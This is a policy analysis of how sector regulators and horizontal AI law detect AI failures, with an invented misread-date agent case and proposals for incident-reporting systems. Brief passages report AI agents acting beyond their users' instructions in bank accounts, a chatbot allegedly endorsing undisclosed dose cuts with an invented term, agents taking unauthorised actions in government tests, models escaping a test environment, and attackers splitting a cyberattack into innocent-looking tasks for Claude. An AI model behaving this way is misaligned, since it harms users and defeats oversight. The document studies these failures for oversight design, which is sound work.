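Sector regulators have had longer to practise. Congress established NHTSA in 1970, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general's office (DOT OIG). The modern laws on credit discrimination and medical devices followed in 1974 and 1976. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, and the AI Act is newer. Age may well explain part of the gap between sector and horizontal law, but it can't explain why three sector regimes of almost the same age have such different records.

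Older regulators aren't necessarily fast either. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that 26 of 27 NHTSA investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own timeliness targets. A DOT OIG audit also found that NHTSA posted investigation documents on its website late, which delays outsiders who want to compare cases. NHTSA's crash-reporting order dates only from 2021.

Staffing is another possible explanation. NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The EU AI Office has 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counts 36 in the unit that uses the new powers over the most capable models. The two agencies' totals aren't comparable, because most of NHTSA's work has nothing to do with automated driving.

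NHTSA's recent history also suggests that total staff numbers matter less for detection than one might expect. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) described the agency's losses that July. The agency still opened the school-bus investigation promptly that October but was slow to check the fix, so the cuts may have harmed follow-up more than detection. The transportation secretary denied that the department had cut any safety-critical employees.

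The visibility of harm explains more of the pattern. Car crashes happen in public, while medical harm is just as physical but harder to trace to software. Faulty credit decisions are even harder to see. The Apple Card was an exception because couples could compare their credit limits, and it drew a response within a month.

Under horizontal law, too, regulators acted faster on failures that people could see. The Italian authority acted within ten days on a ChatGPT leak that was visible to users, while the FTC took years to act on false matches at Rite Aid, where no customer could see the scale of the problem. The main exception is Autopilot, whose crashes were highly visible but looked like ordinary driver inattention.

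Regulators also differ in their access to product data. During its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that the company had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision. No outsider could have assembled that evidence, but NHTSA obtained it only after becoming suspicious. CFPB examiners, by contrast, could look at a lender's data during a routine examination. This may explain why credit has the only clear case of detection by inspection, despite having no reporting trigger.

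The FDA's position is weaker because it depends heavily on what manufacturers tell it. Reuters found at least 16 reports alleging that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The company may be right, but readers can't check because it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

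Horizontal law can also give regulators access to data. The FTC relied on Rite Aid's internal records. According to Wilson Sonsini, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models since August 2026, and it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to examine a product before suspecting a fault seems to matter more than whether a law covers one industry or all of them.

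A narrow reporting trigger can make a regulator look more successful than it is. NHTSA's order covers only crashes, which are easy to recognise and often worth investigating, so dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash never counts against the agency. A broader trigger would bring in more ambiguous events and more reports that lead to no action, even if it also caught more failures.

Medical devices have a broader reporting trigger, but four product categories account for 82% of the 943 reports on AI devices, according to Babic and colleagues. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers a slightly different set of devices, of which 5.2% had reported adverse events after reaching the market and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI.

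Those low rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to notice. The recall data give some support to the second explanation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, manufacturers attributed 109 of 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, which clinicians can easily miss.

Three industries are too few to separate five explanations, especially overlapping ones. Still, vehicles, medical devices and credit all have sector regulators, so the existence of a sector regulator can't explain the differences among them. Visibility and access to data fit the cases better under both kinds of law.

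Specialist knowledge is still a reasonable argument for sector regulators. The CFPB's examiners needed to understand lending as well as software to find fairer versions of the models they tested. The Finnish ombudsman and the FTC also found faults once they had the evidence, but those faults, scoring people by gender and matching one face at 130 stores, were easier to recognise.

### What a fair test would need

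Researchers don't yet have a standard way to compare the two records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. The most useful evidence would come from one product sold under both kinds of law, with records of how often people used it, which software version they had and when each failure first occurred.

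Raw counts of detected errors can mislead when usage differs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program misreads one scan in 1,000 and that American and European hospitals each use it on 500,000 scans a year. Each side would have about 500 errors. If American officials learned of 10 and European officials of 25, the Americans would have detected 2% and the Europeans 5%. But if the European hospitals had used the program on 2.5 million scans, they would have had about 2,500 errors, and 25 would be only 1%. The American system would then have detected the larger share of its errors.

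Data on vehicles come closest to what is needed because companies count miles. Cruise (2023) estimated that its post-collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, a fleet with Cruise's flaw would have one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks on average. An investigator could therefore judge whether a year without one was reassuring.

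For many other AI systems, nobody holds all the data. The Future Society points out that developers understand how a model behaves while the businesses that deploy it see the effects, and that confidentiality clauses typically stop them from sharing what they know. A researcher would need records from both to tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

Diagnostic software sold in both the United States and the EU is an obvious product to compare once the AI Act's rules apply to it in August 2028. Because the software will also remain subject to device law in the EU, the comparison would show what horizontal law adds to sector law, not how horizontal law performs alone. Hospitals and courts also differ between the two places, and either difference could affect how many failures are discovered.

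The AI Act's start date for credit scoring may allow a cleaner comparison. The monitoring and reporting duties mostly won't apply to models released before 2 December 2027, but will apply to those released soon afterwards. Both groups could have the same financial supervisor and similar customers. Researchers could compare how many faults in each group reach an authority, and how quickly. The main weakness is that companies choose their own release dates, and some may rush out their least tested models in November, before the duties begin.

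Researchers would also need to estimate how many failures nobody reported. One method is to compare two separate searches of the same products. Suppose official reports list 40 faults and an independent audit finds 30, 12 of which are also in the reports. The reports included 12 of the audit's 30 faults, or 40%. If they included the same share of all faults, the total would be about 100 (40 ÷ 0.4), and about 42 would be missing from both lists.

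This estimate assumes that a fault's appearance on one list doesn't make it more likely to appear on the other. But both searches will probably favour conspicuous faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The auditors would therefore need to look for faults in ways that don't depend on the categories in the official reporting form.

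## What happens when one general-purpose agent works in several sectors?

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks in many fields. If it makes the same mistake in a pharmacy order, a loan application and a set of driving directions, three regulators may each see a minor event or nothing. The EU has one office with authority over some of these agents in every industry, but the United States has no close equivalent. In the cases documented so far, families, injured users, banks and journalists reported the problems first, and regulators acted later or not at all.

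### What changes when industries share a model

Waymo's faulty school-bus update affected only Waymo's cars. An update to a general-purpose model reaches every company with a product built on that model, except those that have chosen to stay on an older version. A flaw in the update could therefore affect pharmacies, lenders and car companies on the same day.

The information needed to explain the flaw is also divided, because the model's maker may not know that a pharmacy uses it and the pharmacy can't inspect the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's maker should ask what its customers will use the agent for, including uses it could reasonably foresee, instead of whether the technology itself is high-risk. That question is hard to answer for a product that can do almost any office task.

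General-purpose products also move into regulated fields after launch. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The same chatbot drafts emails and plans holidays.

Agents fail differently from a scoring model, which takes in one application and produces one score. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. They explain that such an incident unfolds over multiple reasoning steps, tool uses and memory accesses. Because an agent combines tools and data as it works, the conditions that cause a failure may never have existed during testing. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "cross-layer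 cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of such a system and spreads to others.

### A worked example: the misread date

The following case is invented. In January 2027 a woman in Ohio asks her agent to book a hotel in London. The hotel's confirmation puts the day before the month, and the agent saves a note in its memory that all her documents do the same. Her American documents put the month first, but the agent relies on the note in three later tasks:

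- Her doctor raises the dose of her blood pressure medicine from 02/03/2027, meaning 3 February. The agent reads this as 2 March and reorders the old dose. The pharmacy has valid prescriptions for both.
- She started her job on 06/09/2026, meaning 9 June. The agent tells a lender that she started on 6 September. In mid-February this gives her five months in the job instead of eight, and the lender requires six.
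- The city closes a bridge from 02/11/2027 to 02/12/2027, meaning 11 to 12 February. The agent reads this as 2 November to 2 December and directs her to the bridge on 11 February. She is driving in the dark and hits a barrier.

The flaw is hard to spot because the agent often gets dates right. It can misread an American date only if the day is 12 or lower, so a test using 25 February would not reveal the flaw. Swapping the day and month changes the date only if the two numbers differ, which leaves 12 × 11 = 132 days in the year, or about 36%.

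Suppose many users have the same mistaken note, and each gives the agent three tasks, each containing one random date. About 74% of them would see at least one error, but only 5% would see errors in all three tasks. Of those affected, about 60% would see a single error, which would look like an ordinary slip. Finding the pattern would require comparing different users' records, which only the agent's maker could easily do.

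In the United States, state pharmacy boards oversee the pharmacy, but it filled a valid prescription as ordered. The FDA could regulate the agent only if it counted as a medical device, and a program that reorders existing medicines may not qualify. If the woman's blood pressure stayed high, her doctor would probably suspect the medicine before the software.

Federal and state regulators oversee the lender, which must tell her why it refused her application. For the lender, the true reason is her short time in the job. That is also the best clue to the mistake that anyone receives in this example, because she knows she has worked there for eight months. But she may just correct the form. Credit law doesn't require the lender to report the mistake, and the lender may not know that an agent filled in the application.

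The crash falls within NHTSA's field, but the agency's crash-reporting order covers automated driving and driver assistance, not an assistant that gives directions. If the woman was steering, no company has to report the crash. If driver assistance was on and an airbag deployed, the carmaker would have to report it, but the report might not mention that the assistant chose the route.

The FTC could act against the agent's maker in any of the three industries. However, no rule would require anyone to report these events to the FTC, so it would have to learn of them from complaints or the news. California's law on advanced models wouldn't require a report either, because its definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover them.

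In an EU country such as Ireland, where people write the day before the month, the agent could make the opposite mistake with an American hotel booking. The pharmacy, lender and road authorities would be in much the same position as their American counterparts. The main difference is that the EU's AI Office would generally supervise the agent, whatever its task, if one company had made both the agent and its underlying model. Otherwise, national authorities generally would. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this allocation of authority complex.

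If the woman had a stroke or was badly injured at the bridge, the maker of a highly capable model might have to report it to the AI Office. But the maker would first have to find out, and its own records would show only that the order and the route were completed.

A single refused loan would not be a serious incident. The AI Act will treat the lender's scoring model as high-risk, but in this example the model works correctly and was given a wrong date. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats AI systems linked in a single use as one high-risk system. That might cover an agent the lender connects to its scoring model. It is less clear that it would cover the applicant's agent, especially since the Act's duties for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional use.

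| Step | Place | Who has power? | Is a reporting trigger met? | Who must report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | US | State pharmacy board over the pharmacy; FDA over the agent if it is a device | Probably not | Nobody |
| Medicine | EU | National health authorities; AI Office over some agents | Possibly, if the patient is seriously harmed | Maker of a highly capable model |
| Loan | US | CFPB and state regulators over the lender | No | Nobody |
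| Loan | EU | Financial supervisor; data protection authority | Probably not | Nobody |
| Driving | US | NHTSA over the vehicle | Only if driving automation was on and the crash qualifies | Carmaker or operator |
| Driving | EU | Vehicle and road authorities; AI Office over some agents | Possibly, if somebody is seriously hurt | Maker of a highly capable model |

Probably no one would link the three events in either place. The AI Office might receive reports on the medicine and the crash, but not on the loan, and its staff would still have to recognise that a wrong dose and a closed bridge had the same cause. The woman could connect the events only if she read her agent's memory.

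The agent's maker has the best evidence, if it still exists. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires companies to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months, but doesn't specify that the logs must record tool use or changes to an agent's memory. Even if this agent counted as high-risk, an investigator who asked in August about a note saved in January might find no record of it.

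### Health advice from chatbots

The clearest real cases of alleged harm concern health advice. On 27 October 2026 the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI, alleging that she died of a seizure after ChatGPT coached her on reducing her epilepsy medicine. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot.

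In one exchange, apparently about an antidepressant, Wan asked whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT reportedly agreed, calling this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told *The New York Times*, which first reported the lawsuit, that they had never heard of the term. Patients changing their doses without asking is a familiar hazard, but a product inventing a medical term to justify the change is closer to a novel failure.

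Three months earlier, on 22 July, a former pastor in Florida named Scott Winters had also sued OpenAI, accusing it of practising medicine without a licence. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

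These are allegations, and no court has established what caused Wan's death. In each case the public learned of the alleged failure through a private lawsuit. Lawsuits are slow and reveal only failures serious enough for someone to hire a lawyer. But a chatbot's messages can preserve its exact advice, which is better evidence than most FDA device reports contain.

The accusation of unlicensed practice shows that chatbots don't fit neatly into existing health law. State medical boards discipline doctors, and the FDA's authority over a program depends on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't replace professionals, which helps the company argue that neither set of rules applies. ChatGPT's new space for medical records makes it look more like a medical product, although storing records isn't the same as diagnosing disease.

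### Agents in bank accounts

Banks noticed agents in their customers' accounts through their own monitoring. In October 2026 Axios reported that several large US banks had detected unauthorised activity by agents they had not vetted. An Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites bank sources who said some agents had also acted independently of their users' instructions.

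Banks have long dealt with customers who share their passwords, but an agent that logs in with permission and then does something its user never asked for is a newer problem. A fraud system designed to detect thieves might miss it. The evidence is limited, though, because the sources are unnamed and the banks have not published details of individual cases.

By 2026, some banks had begun to restrict AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain services read-only access to their data. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with makers of agents to prevent cases where customers can't trace money that an agent has moved. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too.

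The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would help many customers and hurt the banks, so a regulator can't assume that every complaint about agents is about safety. Still, bank regulators heard about agents directly from the companies they supervise, whereas no health regulator supervised ChatGPT.

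Regulators are looking more closely at how banks assign liability for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026), published about six and a half weeks after the Axios report. The reported concern is whether the banks' policies are fair to customers. This is a reasonable subject for a bank regulator, but it is a separate question from why some agents ignored their instructions.

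### Assistants in cars

No comparable harm from a general-purpose assistant in a car has come to light, but the conditions for one exist. Tesla has added an assistant called Grok @bot to its robotaxis, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Wilson (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* that the assistant carries out tasks for passengers during the ride and that the fleet is under NHTSA investigation.

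Two AI systems in the same car can therefore be subject to different rules. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers the driving software, but not an assistant that sends a passenger's medical details to the wrong clinic. It would be harder to tell which rules apply if the assistant changed the destination and the new route led the car onto a closed road.

NHTSA can at least investigate companies other than carmakers. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into comma.ai and its openpilot driving software, which owners add to their cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). But openpilot clearly falls within NHTSA's expertise because it helps control the car, and an assistant that only gives bad directions is a weaker candidate for investigation.

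### When reporting duties come from older laws

A study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues shows that these gaps are widespread outside the United States and China. A working duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The researchers looked for such duties and found 27 provisions on reporting, but only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those came from EU law, and the other covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

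Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers France and Germany. In eight provisions, governments had borrowed a reporting system from an older field, such as financial crime, cybersecurity, data protection or online safety. Borrowing is quick, but borrowed systems usually keep their old triggers, so the misread date in Ohio would not trigger a report in most of them.

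Passing an AI law doesn't necessarily solve this problem. South Korea's law places binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Instead, the financial supervisor has separate guidelines asking financial companies to report AI incidents that could become a systemic risk. The guidelines are voluntary, carry no penalty and cover only one industry. A draft rule for developers of the most powerful models might close part of the gap.

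The study also examined 127 prohibitions on certain uses, capabilities or outcomes of AI. 56% of them don't specify who would notice a violation, and more than half of the rest rely on the company to monitor itself. The study covers what official documents require, not what regulators do in practice, so some regulators may be more watchful than their rules suggest.

Every reporting duty in the study requires one organisation to report on what it controls, such as its own model or service. With no body responsible for combining the reports, a flaw visible only by comparing several models or services would probably go unnoticed.

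Some governments look for strange agent behaviour directly. In ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, according to the study. This is a rare example of a government body finding such behaviour through its own tests rather than from a complaint or a company report. But almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on what it finds.

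### Failures caused by several agents

Sometimes no single agent is at fault. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes that one system causes one event. They give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement. Automated trading systems also reacted to each other in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

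Sensible instructions can combine badly. In an example with invented numbers, one shop's agent prices a book 1% below a rival's price, while the rival's agent prices it 5% above the first shop's price because the rival's customers will pay extra for faster delivery. Each round of repricing multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so after 30 rounds a €10 book costs about €32. Both agents have followed their instructions, so neither company would find an error in its own logs.

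The AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems covers interactions between systems where relevant, but its reporting rule could leave some failures unreported. A company must report once it establishes that its system probably played a part, and when two agents are involved, each company could honestly conclude that the other's was responsible.

Several of the examples would fall outside the Act's high-risk reporting rules anyway. Setting fuel prices is not on its list of high-risk uses, and an authority that watches prices across the whole market would be better placed to notice the increase. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers divided their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. The case supports their point that harm can build up over many small steps, but it also shows an advantage of one model serving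 many purposes, since a single company could examine all the tasks together.

They also object that the draft guidance gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report an incident. This seems the more serious gap for general-purpose agents, because outsiders raised the alarm first in most of the cases above.

### Do sector duties still bind the company using the agent?

Defenders of sector regulation have a good reply to much of this. A company that uses an agent must still obey the rules of its industry. For example, a lender whose agent rejects a loan applicant must still give accurate reasons. A bank supervisor can ask about the agent regardless of who built it.

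EU law also requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign people to oversee it, to monitor how it performs and to keep the logs they control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that after a serious incident, these companies must notify the system's provider first and then the authorities. This should help with the problem of divided information, because the provider would hear from companies in different industries.

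The duties are less helpful if companies disagree about who the provider is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that a company takes on the provider's duties under the Act if it changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A firm that used an office assistant to filter job applications might therefore become the provider. But *Boiling the Frog* concludes that in a similar case the duties fall on the maker of the general-purpose agent. The answer probably depends on whether the maker's description of the product allowed for its use in hiring. Until that is settled, each company may expect the other to monitor the system and report its failures.

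The twenty-jurisdiction study supports the reply's claim about enforcement but not its claim about reach. It found 97 provisions on general-purpose AI in sector rules, 25 of which applied to the companies that provide the AI. Only four called for evaluating the model itself, and none of them was enforceable. The enforceable sector provisions all applied to AI already running inside a supervised organisation.

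Suppose the lender in Ohio had used the agent itself to read applications. Examiners could have compared the start dates in its records with applicants' payslips and found the mistake. The lender would then have had to correct its decisions. But it could have done this by adding a date check to its own software, without learning that a note in the agent's memory had caused the mistake. A pharmacy using the same agent would then have had no warning.

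Sector duties cover less when customers bring their own agents. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Beliūnas argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026) that a customer who shares a password with an agent may also take on the losses under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments. Lawyers expect disputes over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

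If the banks' position holds, responsibility moves from a supervised company to a customer with no duty to report and little ability to investigate. This could also make failures harder to detect, because customers who expect the bank to blame them may not mention that they used an agent. The regulators now examining these policies could prevent some of this by limiting how much of the losses banks can shift to customers. This power is a strength of sector law, since a bank cannot avoid its supervisor by blaming the agent's maker.

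In the chatbot cases there was often no regulated company to hold responsible. Wan's doctor had professional duties, but Wan had discussed changing her medicine with ChatGPT without telling the doctor. In the Ohio example, the pharmacy supplied a medicine that the doctor had prescribed, and the lender gave the true reason for its refusal. Both met their obligations, so there was no violation that would lead an inspector to the agent.

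## Which arrangements could catch failures that cross sectors?

To connect the wrong dose, the refused loan and the crash in the Ohio example, someone would need to see reports from a pharmacy, a lender and a road authority together, and suspect that one agent caused all three. Lawmakers and researchers have built or proposed four kinds of arrangement that could help. As things stand, none would be likely to catch the misread date, mainly because no rule would require anyone to report it.

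| Design | Trigger | Who must report | Who can demand data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a shared central unit | Each industry's existing triggers | Companies in regulated industries | Sector regulators | The unit never hears of failures that no industry has to report |
| One reporting desk for all industries | A single list of events set by law | Companies, though anyone may report | The agency that receives the case | Staff may not see which reports belong together |
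| Independent investigator without enforcement powers | A serious accident or a voluntary report | Few people or nobody | The investigator, if the law allows it | It relies on cooperation and can't order a fix |
| Direct supervision of model makers | A serious incident involving the model | Model makers | The supervisor | The maker may not know what happened in a pharmacy or a car |

### Sector regulators with a shared central unit

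The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, supported this design in its 2024 report on AI accountability. Because some sector regulators lack AI expertise, it suggested a central body that could give them technical and legal support. In a fact sheet, NTIA adds that the government could keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, AI incidents and audits. Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* also lists a national platform for receiving reports.

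Organisations that commented on the plan disagreed about how much power a central agency should have. Google DeepMind described a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which an agency such as NIST guides the sector regulators. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" that would also set baseline safety rules and lend its experts to other agencies.

In Ohio, the woman might complain to the state pharmacy board that she had received her old dose. The board would find two valid prescriptions. If its staff suspected that software was involved, and if the federal unit also helped state regulators, they could ask the unit for an engineer, who might find the note in the agent's memory. A search of the incident registry could then turn up the loan and the crash, but only if other regulators had heard of them. A central unit doesn't change what companies must report.

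### One reporting desk for all industries

The US Coast Guard runs a reporting desk for physical accidents called the National Response Center. People who contact it don't need to know which agency is responsible, because it forwards reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe the centre in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws lessons from nine safety-critical American industries.

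With a similar desk for AI, the woman could report the wrong dose, the lender the wrong start date and the city the damaged barrier. The desk would forward each report to the right regulator and keep a copy. The copies would be the most useful part because staff could search all of them for wrong dates, though they would still have to realise that a wrong date had caused the damage to the barrier.

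Few members of the public would contact the desk directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If 300 users noticed a wrong date and behaved the same way, about 30 would contact an agency. A desk that also received companies' complaint records would see far more complaints.

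### An independent investigator

The NTSB traced one of Waymo's school-bus incidents to a remote worker's wrong answer. It has no enforcement powers, which may help it get more information. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because it isn't a regulator and because participants gain access to information about the incident.

Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, aviation workers report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some of which contained information that other sources had missed.

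A railway version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) did much worse than the original. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may have more in common with railways than with aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical information. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI developers have almost no unions.

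An investigator probably wouldn't look into a refused loan or a minor crash in Ohio. But an engineer at the agent's maker who noticed the faulty notes could report them confidentially, before anyone had connected them to an injury. Under the other designs, that engineer would have no equally safe way to report them unless lawmakers added one.

### Direct supervision of model makers

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave the EU AI Office powers to request information, run evaluations, order remedies and impose fines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues. If both penalties use the same turnover figure, daily penalties at the maximum rate would exceed a one-off fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05).

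The office generally supervises an agent only if the company that made the agent also made the underlying model. The faulty note in the Ohio example is in the agent's memory, outside the model, so the office could deal with the flaw in OpenAI's own agent while a national authority deals with the same flaw in a start-up's pharmacy agent built on OpenAI's model.

Where the office does supervise an agent, it could ask the maker to search for similar notes across all its users, with safeguards for their privacy. No pharmacy or bank regulator has that option. But the office would first need a reason to ask.

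In the United States, Congress is considering similar supervision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and it relies on independent organisations to check models.
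- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. An evaluator inside the company might have learned about this before any outsider. But tests before release are poorly suited to finding a mistaken note that an agent will write months later while booking a hotel.

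The reporting part of such a law can be much narrower than the evaluation part. An earlier version of the *FRONTIER Act*, which went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026), defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause damage of over $1 billion.

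Unlike California's law, the July text counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. After a model escaped its developer's testing environment, Congresswoman Erin Houchin, a sponsor, said that same week that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The misread date would not qualify, however many people it affected, unless a single incident caused a disaster.

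A bill about reporting alone might pass sooner. PYMNTS reports that Congressman Nathaniel Moran thinks a separate reporting law would be more likely to win bipartisan support. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that a bill of that name went to a House committee on 25 June.

### Reporting behaviour that hasn't caused harm

All four designs would catch more novel failures if they collected reports of near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

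Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in an agent injures two people a year and causes 300 near misses for each injury. An office that heard of both injuries and one in 50 near misses would expect 14 reports a year. If it acts on four reports in a year, as in the earlier example, it would have a better than 99% chance of acting, compared with 14% if it heard only of the injuries. With 30 near misses per injury instead of 300, the better than 99% chance would fall to about 40%.

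The hard part of requiring companies to report incidents is defining which incidents count. In its comments on a proposed framework for the most advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that "critical safety incident" could become as troublesome as the equivalent term in a 2022 US law on cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of what companies must report was still not settled.

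Companies can exploit unclear or incomplete rules. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied their vehicles had safety defects when NHTSA's requirements were vague, including one that later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified. Some American states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

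A precise list of reportable events would miss novel failures, because nobody can list them in advance. One solution is to require reports of listed events, such as an agent using an account without permission, and to accept voluntary reports of anything a company can't explain. A company could file a short first report and add the cause later, rather than waiting months for a diagnosis.

### Protecting reporters without excusing the harm

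People report fewer incidents if they expect punishment. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave investigators without evidence they need.

But penalties also improve behaviour. When American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Wei and Heim conclude that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, and suggest that governments may need separate ones. A voluntary channel run by a body like NASA could protect honest reports of near misses, while a regulator received mandatory reports of serious harm. The protection should cover the act of reporting, but not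 excuse the injury or a false account like the one Cruise gave NHTSA.

Employees who report problems also need protection from their own companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of FRONTIER, points out that the bill would accept confidential reports from the public but no longer has the whistleblower protections that an earlier draft included. A company could fire an employee for reporting a dangerous model.

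### Who should be able to read the reports?

Reuters found the pattern in the TruDi reports because the FDA's database is public. If only officials can read AI incident reports, nobody else can find what they miss. But a detailed report of how an agent broke into a computer system could help criminals repeat the attack. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, similarly calls the EU's registers of high-risk AI attractive targets for attackers.

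A public version of each report could give the behaviour, industry, date and product involved, and leave out names and technical details of attacks. The July version of FRONTIER offers more limited access by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the same idea in a June draft because the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This is a good safeguard if a federal agency loses interest, but having fifty more prosecutors read the reports might make companies more cautious about filing them.

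### Duplicate reports and a shared name for the model

American companies already face a confusing set of duties to report cyberattacks. Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements, some of them overlapping, across 22 federal agencies. DIGITALEUROPE expects similar overlap in Europe, where one event might fall under the AI Act, data protection law and two cybersecurity laws. It wants companies to report AI incidents through the single entry point that the EU has proposed for cyber and data incidents.

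A single form would reduce the work, but the desk shouldn't discard a second report of the same event. In a study of aircraft striking wildlife, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database and added information to another 7% of reports from other sources. The woman in Ohio and her lender would both report a wrong start date, but only she could say that an agent had filled in the form.

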